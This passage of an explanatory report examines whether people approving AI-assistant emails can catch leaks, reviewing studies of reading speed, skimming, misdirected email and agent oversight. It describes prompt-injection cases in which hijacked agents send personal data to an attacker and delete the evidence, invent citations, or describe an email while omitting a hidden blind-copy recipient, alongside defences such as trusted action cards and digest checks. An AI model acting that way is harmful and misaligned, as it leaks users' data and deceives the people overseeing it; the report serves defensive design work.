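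Reading speed limits how much of a draft a person can read before approving it. Brysbaert (2019), in *How many words do we read per minute?*, combined 190 studies with 18,573 participants and found that adults silently read English non-fiction at an average of 238 words a minute, with most reading between 175 and 300. At the average speed, a 600-word draft takes about two and a half minutes to read. A manager who approves it after 16 seconds has had time to read about 63 words, or roughly a tenth of the draft.

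The table extends the calculation to faster ways of looking at a text. Its speeds for skimming and scanning are older estimates by the reading researcher Ronald Carver, which Brysbaert reviews.

| Way of reading | Words per minute | Words covered in 16 seconds | Time for 600 words |
|---|---|---|---|
| Normal reading, slower adult | 175 | 47 | 3 min 26 s |
| Normal reading, average | 238 | 63 | 2 min 31 s |
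| Normal reading, faster adult | 300 | 80 | 2 min |
| Skimming for the main ideas | 450 | 120 | 1 min 20 s |
| Scanning for a particular word | 650 | 173 | 55 s |

Carver put normal reading at 300 words a minute, well above Brysbaert's average, so his faster speeds may be too high too. *The impact of skim reading and navigation when reading hyperlinks* describes an early experiment in which skimmers went about two and a half times as fast as normal readers, which would be nearly 600 words a minute based on Brysbaert's average. Even at Carver's scanning speed, the manager covers less than a third of the draft in 16 seconds. Scanning also works only for a word she already has in mind, and she has no reason to look for the sawmill's name in a reply to someone else.

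These calculations are less reliable for texts as short as the drafts in Zhang and colleagues' experiment. In studies that used very short passages, average speeds ranged from just over 100 to nearly 400 words a minute, according to the British Psychological Society. At 238 words a minute, the drafts in the experiment take between 13 and 20 seconds to read. Sixteen seconds could be enough to read one of them properly, so someone who pauses that long before clicking may have fully checked a short reply or only glanced at a long one.

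People under time pressure read faster, but they also skip more of the text. Bai, Jin and colleagues (2026), in *Hierarchical resource rationality explains human reading behaviour*, tracked the eyes of 39 people who had 30, 60 or 90 seconds to read a text. With 30 seconds, participants read 191 words a minute, compared with 166 when they had 90. They also skipped more words and went back to earlier text much less often. They answered 59% of multiple-choice questions correctly, compared with 83% with 90 seconds. Participants knew they would be tested, which gave them more reason to read carefully than a dialog normally does.

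### Where in a draft is a leak easiest to miss?

Studies of skimming disagree about where readers focus their attention. In *Text Skimming*, people spent more time on text that came early in a paragraph, near the top of a page or on an earlier page. In *Skim reading by satisficing*, Duggan and Payne use eye-movement data to suggest that this happens because skimmers read a passage until it stops giving them new information fast enough, then jump to the next section.

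This would make the manager most likely to miss a leak at the end of a paragraph. She opens the draft to check that it answers the supplier's question. Once she has found the delivery dates, she would expect little of use in the rest of that paragraph and may move on before she reaches the sawmill's price.

*One page of text* found, by contrast, that skimmers spent much less time on the page than normal readers but spread that time more evenly over it. If the manager skims like this, she is no more likely to miss private information in the last paragraph than in the first, though she may look at either paragraph too briefly to take it in.

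It is also unclear whether skimmers slow down for the sentences that matter. Duggan and Payne found that skimmers could direct their attention to the most important information. In *The impact of hyperlinks, skim reading and perceived importance when reading*, readers spent longer on sentences that people had rated as important, but the effect was weaker when they skimmed. None of these experiments asked skimmers to look for something that should not be there. *One page of text* had people check spelling, and they spent much longer on the text than the skimmers. But a reader can spot a misspelling without thinking about who will receive the message. A skimmer who is good at finding the answer to the supplier's question could pass over a sentence about a rival's contract because it may be unimportant to that question.

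## Do people notice that their assistant has been hijacked?

The purchasing manager can stop the leak by noticing the sawmill's prices in the draft and deleting them, even if she doesn't know that anyone has attacked her assistant. If she also realised that the supplier's email was steering it, she could check what the assistant had already sent, keep it away from that email and warn her colleagues.

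In 2026, researchers used HAT-Lab, a platform that simulates everyday and professional work with AI agents, to test whether people notice such attacks. The 303 participants seldom noticed anything wrong, and they missed most attacks even when a warning interrupted their work.

### Nine scenarios and three kinds of warning

The researchers recruited participants through Prolific, a site that pays people to take part in studies. About half used language models every day, and nearly nine in ten had a degree. Each participant worked through three of nine scenarios with an agent running on GPT-4o, and nobody told them beforehand that the study was about attacks.

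In eight of the nine scenarios, someone had tampered with what the agent read. For example, a hidden instruction in a CV made the agent rank that candidate higher. In the ninth, the agent copied a mention of the user's recent heart surgery from a medical appointment into a flight booking, without any attack.

The mail scenario is closest to the manager's case. Participants asked the agent to review and answer their email. Without asking, the agent followed instructions in one message to gather personal information from the other emails, send it to the attacker, and then delete both the request and its own reply.

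Participants saw one of three warnings:

- a disclaimer at the start of the session, much like a cookie notice
- a small icon and warning beside every response from the agent
- an alert that interrupted the work when the agent produced something suspicious, and stayed until the participant acknowledged it

The researchers then asked, "Did you notice anything unusual or questionable in the agent's output?" They counted both "yes" and "unsure" as noticing. The percentages below come from the paper, and the counts are reconstructed from its other figures.

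| Warning | All participants | IT professionals | Everyone else |
|---|---|---|---|
| One-time disclaimer | 8.6% (47 of 549) | 6.8% (14 of 207) | 9.6% (33 of 342) |
| Persistent reminder | 20.0% (36 of 180) | 18.4% (16 of 87) | 21.5% (20 of 93) |
| Interrupting alert | 25.0% (45 of 180) | 22.2% (14 of 63) | 26.5% (31 of 117) |

The counts are of scenarios, not people. The paper's abstract describes the 8.6% as a share of participants, but it matches 47 of the 549 scenarios that group completed, and no whole number of people in the group gives 8.6%. Of the 303 participants, 85 (28%) noticed at least one of their three attacks.

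The paper is also inconsistent about how many people saw each warning. The text describes balanced groups of 101, 103 and 99, but two tables list 183, 60 and 60. The results must be based on the table sizes, because only those produce the paper's overall noticing rate of 14.1%. The sizes in the text would give 17.8%.

The uneven group sizes matter for the comparison between warnings. Random assignment with equal odds would practically never produce groups of 183, 60 and 60, so the researchers must have assigned people in some other way, which they don't explain. If they ran the disclaimer group at a different time or recruited it differently, that could account for part of the rise from 8.6% to 25.0%, which is far too large to be chance. The difference between the reminder and the alert is only nine scenarios out of 180, which could easily be chance.

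### Why did the alert help so little with email?

The interrupting alert made a large difference in some scenarios and a small one in others. The paper gives figures for four of them.

| Scenario | What the agent did | Noticed with disclaimer | Noticed with alert |
|---|---|---|---|
| Web search | Stopped searching and invented its citations | 9.8% | 50% |
| Cover letter | Put a German spelling of "university" into an English letter | 6.3% | 40% |
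| Email | Sent personal information to an attacker and deleted the evidence | 9.3% | 15% |
| Travel booking | Added $10 to a competitor's fare | 7.9% | 15% |

According to the researchers, an alert helps only if people can easily check whether something is wrong. Someone who is interrupted while writing a cover letter can reread it and spot a word that doesn't belong. Checking whether an email is genuine or going through a travel itinerary takes more work, and people who are busy with a task tend to guess instead.

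The figures with only the disclaimer are consistent with this explanation. Participants noticed the email attack about as often as the two that were supposedly easy to check, so ease of checking seems to have mattered only once something prompted people to check. But the web search scenario fits the explanation poorly. Noticing rose most there, even though people normally have to look up a citation to discover that it is invented, which takes longer than rereading an email. The researchers also report no measure of how long checking took or how hard people found it, so their ranking of the scenarios by effort is their own judgement.

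Another explanation is that the evidence was missing. The mail agent had deleted the attacker's message and its own reply, so a participant who checked the mailbox after an alert might have found nothing suspicious. In the travel scenario, the agent never showed the competitor's real fare. By contrast, the invented citations and the misspelled word were in text that participants could see.

The two explanations lead to different remedies. If checking takes too much effort, designers need to make it quicker. If the evidence was missing, even an ordinary confirmation dialog would help, because it shows the email before the agent can send it or delete anything.

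Some of the differences in the table may also be due to chance. If the researchers divided the 60 people in the alert group evenly, about 20 of them saw each scenario, and 15% is three people. With so few people, the true rate for email could plausibly be anywhere from 3% to 38%. The difference between email and web search (three people against ten) is probably real, but the difference between email and the cover letter (three against eight) could be chance.

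### Noticing is different from refusing

None of these percentages is an approval rate, because the mail agent sent its reply by itself and participants had no draft to approve or refuse. A 15% rate of noticing therefore doesn't mean that *r*, the chance that a user refuses a leak the dialog shows, is 0.15. Hossain and colleagues' volunteers, who decided on each action before it happened, refused far more than 15% of the harmful ones.

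The researchers also set a low bar by counting people who answered "unsure" as having noticed. When asked to describe what had gone wrong, people did so correctly in only 2.7% of cases with the disclaimer and 17.2% with the alert. Most people who noticed something under the disclaimer couldn't say what it was, and the alert looks more useful by this stricter measure than in the main results.

Some of the answers may not have been about the attack. A participant who had just dismissed an alert about suspicious output could have been thinking of the alert when asked about anything unusual. Because every scenario contained a failure, the experiment didn't measure how often people report something odd when the agent has done nothing wrong. If they do so in 5% of harmless sessions, such reports would account for more than half of the 8.6%.

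The timing of the questions could also have raised the rates. The sample questionnaire for the cover letter scenario has a question about whether anything seemed unusual and reveals the manipulation two questions later. According to the paper, participants answered the questions about anomalies after all the tasks. If they instead filled in a questionnaire after each scenario, they knew about the first attack when they started the second.

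Most of these problems would make people look more observant than they are, so they don't undermine the main finding that people rarely discover afterwards that their agent has acted for someone else. This matters most when no dialog appears. If the manager has allowed her assistant to send without asking, or an automatic check has approved the email, she would have to notice the leak afterwards. The HAT-Lab results suggest that she usually won't, particularly if the assistant has removed traces of the email from her mailbox.

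### Does technical expertise help?

IT professionals were less likely than other participants to notice the hijacking with each of the three warnings, a pattern the researchers call the "Expert's Paradox". In one coding scenario, an agent recommended a malicious software package whose name resembled a real one's. With only the disclaimer, none of the IT professionals noticed, compared with 8.1% of the others. In another, where planted text skewed the agent's assessment of a job candidate's code, 9.1% of IT professionals and 13.5% of the others noticed.

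According to the researchers, experts use their knowledge to judge the agent's output, and a good result makes them trust the process behind it. That is plausible, but the data are too weak to establish a paradox. The differences of three or four percentage points in the first table could be chance, individually or together. The researchers also directed people with relevant backgrounds to the coding and medical scenarios, so the two groups didn't face the same mix of attacks. The results do show that working in IT gave people no visible advantage.

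Skill did seem to help in a different experiment. In *Looks Fine to Me* (Dissanayake, Weerasinghe and colleagues, 2026), 36 people completed Python tasks with a coding agent. In some tasks, the agent's code passed the automatic checks but contained a hidden defect. Participants fixed 28 of 71 such defects. People who rated themselves beginners fixed 16.7%, intermediate programmers 39.1% and advanced programmers 57.1%, although there were only six beginners and seven advanced programmers.

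The two results are compatible. In the Python experiment, the fault was in the code and participants had to deliver working code, so they needed programming skill. Most of the HAT-Lab attacks had nothing to do with programming, and participants were trying to get something else done. The manager's knowledge of timber contracts would help her catch a wrong price in the draft, but it would be less likely to make her wonder why the assistant had opened a rival's contract to answer a question about delivery dates.

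Confidence was not a reliable guide to whether people caught the problem in either experiment. On HAT-Lab, people who had said they were good at spotting problems with AI noticed 8.0% of attacks, about the same as the 8.9% noticed by people who were less sure. Dissanayake and colleagues' participants rated their confidence at 4 or 5 out of 5 on 34 of the 43 hidden defects that they failed to fix and gave a rating for. Time spent was a better guide, as participants took 10.8 minutes on average when they caught the defect and 5.8 when they missed it.

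### Trust before and after the attack

Before the HAT-Lab tasks began, participants rated their trust in AI systems from 1 to 5. Those who later noticed at least one attack had given an average rating of 3.68, compared with 3.96 among those who noticed none. The participants who noticed an attack were also more likely to have had problems with AI before (81% against 65%).

The link with initial trust is weak, though. When the researchers instead compared people with low and high initial trust, both groups noticed about 8% of attacks. Trust in the agent's work on the particular task was a much better predictor of whether people noticed attacks. People with low trust noticed 23% of them, and people with higher trust noticed 7%. But participants gave those ratings after finishing the task, so noticing something odd may have lowered their trust.

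Having experienced a failure seems to help people notice it somewhat better. In *Babysitting AI Agents*, Mittal, Neville and colleagues (2026) asked 73 experienced users about ways agents can depart from what users expect. Those who had experienced a particular failure considered it easier to notice than did those who only thought it could happen. The failures that participants rated most severe were also the ones they considered hardest to notice.

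Fewer of these users had experienced exposure of sensitive information than any other failure. Such leaks may be rare, but users can report only the ones they know about, and when an agent sends data to the wrong person, the user's task usually still looks finished. A user who has never noticed a leak therefore can't conclude much from that.

Some HAT-Lab participants trusted the agents more afterward, including people who had missed an attack. According to the researchers, this often happened with the reminder and the alert. One IT professional who had noticed nothing said the alert had "improved my overall sense of safety". Such participants took the warning as evidence that someone was looking after security.

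The researchers also asked people to rate how pleasant the experience was, from 1 to 5. They take the alert group's high ratings as a sign that people welcome useful interruptions. The ratings are less reassuring when split by whether people noticed an attack.

| Warning | Pleasantness, people who noticed | Pleasantness, people who did not |
|---|---|---|
| One-time disclaimer | 3.86 | 4.12 |
| Persistent reminder | 3.87 | 4.30 |
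| Interrupting alert | 3.96 | 4.59 |

Among people who noticed the hijacking, the type of warning made hardly any difference. The alert's high ratings came mainly from people it had failed to protect. A company that judged its warnings by customer satisfaction could therefore keep one that makes people feel safe without helping them notice a hijacking.

### Watching an agent use the web

HAT-Lab participants mostly judged an agent's results, but the 22 people in *Dark Patterns Meet GUI Agents* (Tang, Chen and colleagues, 2025) watched an agent at work and could object along the way. The threat was also different because the agent visited web pages that contained dark patterns, designs that manipulate visitors into choices they wouldn't otherwise make, such as a pre-ticked box that allows data sharing. A person can see everything that misleads the agent on these pages, which contain no secret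 instructions for it.

The researchers built 16 shopping, social media and video sites, each with one dark pattern. Every participant did eight tasks alone and oversaw OpenAI's Operator, a web-browsing agent, on the other eight by watching recordings of it. They could pause at any time, approve the agent's actions by letting the video continue, or object by skipping the task. They did not know that the study was about manipulation.

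On average, participants in Tang and colleagues' study avoided the manipulation 72% of the time when doing the tasks alone and 85% of the time when overseeing Operator. The paper's table shows that they did better with Operator in ten of the 16 tasks and worse in two. In the other four, everyone avoided the manipulation with or without Operator. The paper's text overstates this benefit, saying that people were less likely to fall for the manipulation in 14 tasks when they oversaw the agent.

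Much of that improvement may be due to Operator itself. In an earlier phase of the study, Operator ran the same tasks with nobody watching. It avoided 11 of the manipulations and stopped to ask the user in the other five. An overseer could usually succeed on those 11 by letting the video play. The other five are a better test of the overseer, because Operator left the decision to the user.

| Manipulation where Operator stopped to ask | Avoided when working alone | Avoided when overseeing Operator |
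|---|---|---|
| Confusingly worded consent box | 45.5% | 81.8% |
| Harmful setting selected in advance | 33.3% | 80.0% |
| Pressure to disclose information | 25.0% | 50.0% |
| Relevant information disguised | 20.0% | 33.3% |
| Registration that only looked compulsory | 40.0% | 25.0% |

Participants avoided these five manipulations 54% of the time on average when overseeing, compared with 33% when working alone. Being asked seems to help, but nearly half of the manipulations still succeeded. Each percentage is based on only about 11 people, so one or two of them could account for the apparent decline for registration.

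People reported seeing no manipulation in 66% of tasks when overseeing an agent and 59% when working alone, although they avoided more of it when overseeing. Tang and colleagues attribute this to people often ending a task as soon as the agent did something unexpected, such as not scrolling through the terms and conditions, without working out whether the page was deceptive. In the formula for the approval step, these are refusals of type *s*, which users make without having seen the problem. Participants could skip a task without consequences, but the manager still has to answer her supplier.

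The participants' attention also narrowed to whatever the agent was doing. Several looked only at the product it had selected and missed what was happening elsewhere on the page. "I did not even see other ones," one said. The screen made this worse by showing the agent's plan in one panel and its actions in another. Eight participants said they switched between the two and often missed actions as a result. Thirteen had to guess why the agent had made a choice.

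The manager could have the same difficulty with a confirmation dialog. It directs her attention to the assistant's reply, and she may never ask whether the assistant should have opened the sawmill contract. She does have one advantage over Tang and colleagues' participants, because an email draft stays still while she reads it.

People may also misjudge the web pages themselves. *The Obvious Invisible Threat* tested six web agents and 39 people on pages with misleading content, including instructions hidden in fine print. The agents were highly vulnerable, but the people also fell for many of the attacks. People who don't read the fine print when they browse on their own are unlikely to read it when an agent browses for them.

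In a later experiment on the live web, *Comparing Human Oversight Strategies for Computer-Use Agents* (Chen, Zhang and colleagues, 2026) compared four forms of oversight with 48 participants. Agents took fewer problematic actions under the plan-based forms, but participants were not correspondingly better at stopping such an action once it was visible. Interviews suggested that people needed to recognise when a decision called for their judgement, as well as have a way to intervene. The manager may not recognise this when asked to approve one more polite reply to a supplier.

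## Can people tell a wrong recipient from a right one?

In the supplier case, the draft has the right recipient but the wrong content. A draft can also leak private data by being addressed to the wrong person. If the purchasing manager asks her assistant to send the sawmill contract to a colleague in finance, the text may be exactly what she wanted, and the only sign of a leak may be a few characters in the address line.

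### How often do people misaddress their own email?

Misdirected email was the type of incident organisations most often reported to the UK's data protection regulator, the Information Commissioner's Office (ICO), in the last three months of 2024. It made up 21% of reports, according to Osterman Research's *Misdirected communications* (2025). In 2023, organisations reported 1,744 misdirected emails, or 16% of reports, according to the security vendor Beyond Encryption. ICO figures show a record 4,604 incidents between July and September 2026, of which 1,371 were cyber incidents, according to Martin's *Record number of cyber incidents reported to UK privacy regulator* (2026). The other 3,233 include misdirected emails, but Martin doesn't count them separately.

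Other countries have the same problem. Ireland's Data Protection Commission (DPC) received 6,521 valid breach notifications in 2025, and half of the cases involved correspondence (letters as well as email) sent to the wrong recipient, according to its *Annual Report 2025* (2026). In Australia, OAIC's *Latest Notifiable Data Breach statistics for January to June 2025* attributes 193 of 532 notifications to human error. Email to the wrong recipient accounted for 44% of those, according to Sparke Helmore's *OAIC's Notifiable Data Breaches statistic dashboard*. That is about 85 cases, or 16% of all notifications. ODPA's *Encouraging signs in latest personal data breach statistics* reports that email to the wrong recipient was still the most common breach in Guernsey in early 2026.

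These figures don't give the chance that a particular email goes to the wrong person, because the regulators don't count correctly sent emails. The figures also leave out mistakes that nobody discovers or reports. They aren't directly comparable between countries, because Australia's scheme covers breaches likely to cause serious harm, while 55% of the breaches reported in Ireland posed little or no identifiable risk.

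*The awful agony of the misdirected email* (The Irish Times, 2023) describes a poll which found that about 40% of workers in the United States and the UK had recently emailed the wrong person. But 20% also claimed to have lost their job as a result, which is hard to believe and makes the 40% figure less convincing.

The breach reports show that people often miss a wrong address that they entered themselves. The manager, by contrast, only checks an address that the assistant filled in, so she can't make a typing mistake and may look at it with fresh eyes. But she may have thought only about "Anna in finance" and never about the address, and so have nothing to compare it with.

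### Why a wrong address can look right

*Facemail* (Lieberman, 2006), an MIT master's thesis, lists three common mistakes in addressing email: mistyping an address, clicking "Reply to all" instead of "Reply", and using the wrong address altogether. Osterman Research also blames the type-ahead feature in Outlook and other email programs, which suggests addresses as the user types. The suggested names begin with the same letters as the intended one, so the wrong recipient often looks similar to the right one.

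Fiosrú, Ireland's police watchdog, logged 38 data breaches in 2025 and the first half of 2026, according to TheStory.ie's *Laptop left in a taxi and a letter sent accidentally* (2026). In one, an email meant for the watchdog's own data protection unit went to the data protection office at Dublin Bus. Someone glancing at the address could have seen the words they expected and missed that the organisation was wrong. The email disclosed only staff members' email addresses, and Dublin Bus confirmed deleting it.

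In another of Fiosrú's mistakes, a member of staff had to send sixteen update letters to the Garda Commissioner, who heads the Irish police, and to a complainant. The complainant's letter went to the Commissioner by mistake. Checking that the Commissioner was a real and expected correspondent wouldn't have caught this, because the Commissioner was the right recipient for other letters in the same batch. The manager faces the same problem when she writes to several timber suppliers in one afternoon, because every address is familiar but only one is right for each contract.

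It is similarly hard to tell whether an outside recipient is wrong. The manager may work with hauliers, auditors and designers whose addresses all have different endings, so an unfamiliar company name is no reason for alarm. A familiar contact may also have changed jobs. In *Beyond cyber* (2025), the law firm Slaughter and May advises organisations to turn off address suggestions or remind staff to remove old entries, for instance when a contact has moved to another company. An email to that contact's new address would reach the person the manager had in mind, but that person might now work for the sawmill's competitor.

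Personal accounts are even harder to check, because anyone can open one with a free email provider under the finance director's name, and the part of the address after the @ sign would be genuine. The manager could reject every personal address, but colleagues sometimes use them for work. Several breaches in Guernsey in the last quarter of 2025 arose this way, according to ODPA's *Improved breach reporting by employees in final quarter of 2025*. She could tell the director's real personal account from a stranger's only if she already knew the address.

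A wrong recipient is harder to catch in a long list of invitees, partly because the reader has to find the name. Suppose, using invented numbers, that the assistant proposes a meeting invitation with the contract attached, and one of the 24 invitees doesn't belong. If the manager reads six names at random, she has a one in four chance of seeing the wrong one. If she would recognise it as wrong half the time, her chance of catching it is one in eight. Reading the whole list raises that chance only to one in two, because she still has to know who should be there.

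Even a careful check against the company's records sometimes fails because the records are wrong. Slaughter and May describe how Equiniti, a pension administrator, posted more than 400 benefit statements to incorrect addresses. Equiniti had entered the new addresses supplied by the police service whose pensions it managed, but a computer error put the old ones on the letters. Of the 731 breaches reported to the DPC under Ireland's separate rules for electronic communications, 22% involved customer details that someone had recorded incorrectly, so messages went to the wrong email address or phone number. If an assistant took an address from an outdated contact entry, the manager would see an address that matches her contacts.

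These breaches are accidents, so the wrong recipient is whoever happened to be near the right one in a list or database. An attacker who hijacks an assistant can choose an address that looks like the right one. Breach figures are therefore weak evidence of how often the manager would catch a deliberately disguised recipient, though presumably she would do so less often than with a random one.

### What experiments on fake websites suggest

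The closest experimental evidence comes from studies of phishing, in which an attacker poses as a trusted person or company to obtain information. Jackson, Simon and colleagues (2007), in *An Evaluation of Extended Validation and Picture-in-Picture Phishing Attacks*, asked 27 people to each classify 12 websites as fraudulent or legitimate. Some of the fraudulent sites used a homograph attack, an address that uses lookalike characters to resemble a real one. Others used a picture-in-picture attack, in which the page displays an imitation browser window with a reassuring address.

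The two attacks were equally effective, and no other technique in the experiment did better. Extended validation certificates, a browser feature that appeared only on legitimate sites, didn't help participants identify either attack.

The experiment divided only 27 people into three groups, so it could have missed a modest benefit, and it dates from the time of Internet Explorer 7. But the participants had an easier job than the manager in one important respect, because judging the sites was their whole task, while she is trying to get an email out. *Revisiting Email Spoofing Attacks* (2018), a study of warnings about unverified senders, notes that traditional user studies are limited in how well they capture realistic behaviour, so it combined role-playing experiments with deceptive phishing tests.

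The failure of the certificates suggests that a warning beside unknown recipients may work better than a green tick beside known ones. A mark that appears only on legitimate sites protects people only if they notice when it's missing. With ticks, the manager would likewise have to notice that one name in the list lacked one, whereas a warning would give her something to see.

### Judging a recipient is different from judging a sender

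In some ways, a recipient is easier to judge than a sender. An attacker can forge the sender's address on an incoming email so that it appears to come from the real supplier, but an outgoing email goes to the address on it. If the dialog shows the full address and approval allows sending only to that address, the manager knows where the email will go, though she may not know who reads mail there.

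The name beside the address is much weaker evidence than the address itself, because a hijacked assistant that fills in the recipient field may supply both. It could put the finance director's name next to a stranger's address. A dialog that displays only the name would then hide the address, the only part that could reveal the leak. The name is more useful when the email program looks it up in the company directory by address.

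In other ways, a wrong recipient is harder to spot than a phishing email. Someone who receives a phishing email can become suspicious of its wording, its link or its request for a password. The manager is checking a draft written by her own assistant, and the wording may be faultless, so the address may be the only sign that something is wrong. She also has less reason to be on guard, because the draft concerns a task she has just asked for, whereas companies warn their staff about emails from strangers.

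*Social Phishing* describes how a "friendly" email can tempt recipients to reveal more than they otherwise would. A familiar name in the address line could also make the manager less careful, although sending a document to a colleague differs from answering a friend's message.

### Labels, warnings and faces

Besides the address, email programs can show senders an external-recipient label, which marks anyone outside the organisation. Slate describes a similar early feature in the business version of Gmail, where the "To" field could turn orange. The label suits people who rarely write to outsiders, but it is less informative for the manager, whose job is to deal with suppliers.

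Suppose one email in 1,000 has the wrong recipient, and nine in ten of those wrong recipients are outside the company. All the numbers in this example are invented. The table shows what would happen over 10,000 emails for the manager and for a payroll clerk who rarely writes to outsiders.

| | Purchasing manager | Payroll clerk |
|---|---|---|
| Correctly addressed emails that go outside | 40% | 2% |
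| Correct emails with a label | 3,996 | 200 |
| Wrong emails with a label | 9 | 9 |
| Labelled emails for each wrong one | 445 | 23 |

The label appears on the same nine mistakes in both jobs. But the manager would have to investigate about 445 labelled emails to find each mistake, compared with only 23 for the clerk, so the manager has good reason to ignore the label.

A warning based on past correspondence can be more selective. In 2009 Google introduced an experimental Gmail feature that learned which groups of people a user most often wrote to, and warned the user when a message didn't fit the pattern. *Gmail tool catches misdirected messages* (2009) reports that Google's engineers gave the example of sending personal information to "some random guy named Bob instead of Bob the HR rep". An external-recipient label wouldn't catch this if both Bobs worked for the same company. Slaughter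 and May still recommend checking addresses against past patterns of recipients. The method has less information to use when the manager writes to only one person or to a new supplier.

Highlighting the domain, the part of the address after the @ sign, would make a Dublin Bus address easier to distinguish from a Fiosrú one. It would help less with a lookalike domain, because drawing attention to the characters doesn't make them easier to tell apart. It wouldn't help with a personal account, whose domain identifies the email provider but not the person.

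Lieberman's Facemail instead shows the recipients' faces while the user writes. He argues that faces are much more usable than text and let people check the recipients at a glance. This would help users notice that they had picked the wrong Bob. It could also make an accidental "Reply to all" obvious, because the user would see a crowd instead of the one person they expected. Slate favoured the same idea, arguing that email is too abstract and that a message to the boss looks like any other.

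Lieberman also had to work out how to find a picture for each address and how to display the members of a mailing list. If the software chose pictures by name, a stranger's account in the finance director's name could appear with the director's face, which would make the leak look safer than it would with no picture. Even a correct picture helps only if the manager knows the person.

The aids therefore catch different mistakes. The table below shows what each could contribute in the manager's case, based on how the aids work rather than on test results.

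| Wrong recipient | External label | Highlighted domain | Warning from past patterns | Face |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Colleague with a similar name | No help | No help | May help | Helps if she knows them both |
| Former colleague at a new company | Helps | Helps if she reads it | May help if the address is new | No help, as the face is right |
| Stranger's account in a colleague's name | Helps | Shows only the email provider | Helps if the address is new | Can mislead if matched by name |
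| Extra outsider among many invitees | Little help if others are outsiders too | Little help in a long list | May help | Easy to miss in a crowd |

To measure how much an aid raises *r*, the chance of a refusal, researchers would have to include both correct and wrong recipients and give participants a task other than checking addresses.

After its breaches, Fiosrú introduced software meant to ensure that staff verify external recipients and sensitive attachments before sending, according to TheStory.ie. Like a confirmation dialog, this check can fail if staff click through it. Osterman Research recommends training people to double-check recipients but warns that this won't always work. An employer can also restrict whom an AI assistant may write to, which doesn't depend on anyone noticing a wrong address.

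All these aids fail when the recipient is legitimate but shouldn't receive the content. The timber supplier is a real company that the manager has written to before, and it is waiting for her reply. An external label would mark it as an outside company, as it does every supplier. The domain would be genuine, the address would match her past correspondence, and the face would be that of the person she meant to answer. She could check the whole address line, find nothing wrong, and still send the supplier its rival's prices.

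## What if the dialog does not show everything that will be sent?

In the formula for the approval step, *d* depends on whether the dialog shows the leak and whether the approval is tied to the exact content being sent. A short preview can leave out many parts of an email that may contain private data, and an application can also send something other than what the user approved.

### What can a preview leave out?

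The table compares typical previews with the message that leaves the account.

| Part of the message | How a preview can omit it | What complete display requires |
|---|---|---|
| Body | Shows only the first lines, or loses text through formatting | The whole text, with anything invisible marked |
| Quoted thread | Folds the earlier messages, or the mail program adds them later | The quoted text in full |
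| Attachments | Shows only the file name | The contents, or a notice that the application can't inspect them |
| Blind-copy recipients | Lists only the main recipients | Every address that will receive a copy |
| Links | Shows the wording but not the destination | The full address and, for a shared file, who can open it |
| Calendar invite | Shows the title and time, and shortens the guest list | The whole description and every guest, including members of groups |

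The quoted thread is easy to forget. If the manager and a colleague discussed the sawmill's terms earlier in that thread, a harmless answer about delivery dates could go out with their comments quoted below it.

Printing the full tool call doesn't always solve the problem, because the mail service may add information that the call doesn't contain. When an application uses Microsoft's reply-to-all function, it can supply just a comment and identify the original email. The service then adds the sender and all the original recipients, so an exact copy of the call would show the manager no addresses. Even an ordinary reply may not go to the visible sender, because Microsoft sends it to the original email's reply-to address if there is one. The application has to look up these addresses before it shows her the draft.

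Some applications make the full call available but don't show it by default. OpenAI's *ChatGPT Developer mode* advises people to review a tool's input carefully before approving a change, but they have to expand the call's details to see all of it. According to Microsoft, Microsoft 365 Copilot displays the data a plugin will send, alongside text that the plugin's developer can write in advance. That text describes a type of action, such as searching budgets, so it can't alert the manager to a particular price.

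The Model Context Protocol (2025), a widely used standard for connecting assistants to tools, recommends showing users a tool's inputs before the call, "to avoid malicious or accidental data exfiltration". An application can therefore follow the standard without showing the inputs.

### What if the assistant writes the summary?

A summary is quicker to read than the full email, but it leaves something out. If the assistant writes the summary, the same model that misjudged what belonged in the email also selects what the summary includes. An assistant that quoted the sawmill's contract because the figures seemed helpful might describe its draft as "delivery dates, with some pricing context", while a hijacked assistant might omit the prices.

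*Approve What, Exactly?* (Kodathala, Pollishetty and Cargill, 2026) gives an example in which a user asks an agent to email a report to their boss. The agent adds a blind copy to another address and describes the email accurately, except that it leaves out the copy. Fifteen language models acted as approvers, and all of them approved the email when they saw this description. They all refused when they saw a card listing both recipients, which separate software had built from the tool call. The test used models rather than people, but a person couldn't have found the second address in the agent's description either.

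Irshad, Mughees and colleagues (2026), in *The Verifiable Action Card*, express the difference as two formulas for σ, the description that the user sees. In an ordinary dialog for a web-browsing agent,

σ = *f*(*ℓ*, *m*)

where *ℓ* is a label from the web page and *m* is text from the model. An attacker who controls the page can influence both. Their card instead uses

σ = *g*(θ(*a*), *I*)

where θ(*a*) stands for the real details of the action *a*, such as its recipient, and *I* is the instruction that the user typed. A hijacked model can still propose a harmful action, but it can no longer choose how the dialog describes it.

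Researchers have shown that an agent can get approval for one action and carry out another. *Temporary Authority, Permanent Effects* (Santos-Grueiro, 2026) counts 12 security advisories about such failures in three agent products. All of these failures have since been fixed.

### How can an application guarantee that it sends what the user saw?

In *What You Approve Is What Executes*, Weng (2026) calls this guarantee consent integrity. The idea comes from digital signatures, where the document on the screen must match the one the person signs. Weng sets four conditions for AI agents: a trusted program must build the display from the real action, the display must show everything relevant to security, the agent must be unable to alter or answer it, and no other action may run under the approval.

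Suppose the manager's assistant answers the supplier by making a reply-to-all call with a 150-word comment and an attached delivery schedule. An application that met these conditions could handle the call in four steps.

1. The application, not the model, builds the display. It asks the mail service who will receive the reply and finds the supplier's sales office and a haulier who was on the original email. It then assembles the full message, including the quoted thread. If the dialog includes the assistant's summary, a label marks it as unverified.
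2. The application shows everything relevant or flags what it can't inspect. The manager sees the whole comment, including the sawmill's price, and the contents of the schedule. If the schedule has a password, the dialog warns her that nobody has checked the file.
3. When she approves, the application fixes that version of the message. It can do this by calculating a cryptographic digest, a short fingerprint of the recipients, text and attached files. Changing one digit in the schedule produces a different digest.
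4. Just before sending, the application calculates the digest of the outgoing message. If the two digests differ, it cancels the email and shows her a new dialog.

With *H* as the digest function, the application sends the email only if

*H*(message about to go out) = *H*(message the user approved)

For this to work, the application has to put every message into a standard form first. Otherwise, listing the same recipients in a different order could change the digest and block a harmless email.

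The complete display gives the manager a chance to see the sawmill's price, and the digest prevents the assistant from changing what she approves. If she deletes the price and approves the rest, the assistant can't put the price back before the email goes out. It also can't replace the schedule with another file of the same name that contains the sawmill's terms.

Kodathala and colleagues' system also stores the approved call and runs that copy. If the agent submits the call again with different details, the system refuses it. The manager's application could likewise keep the finished email and send only that.

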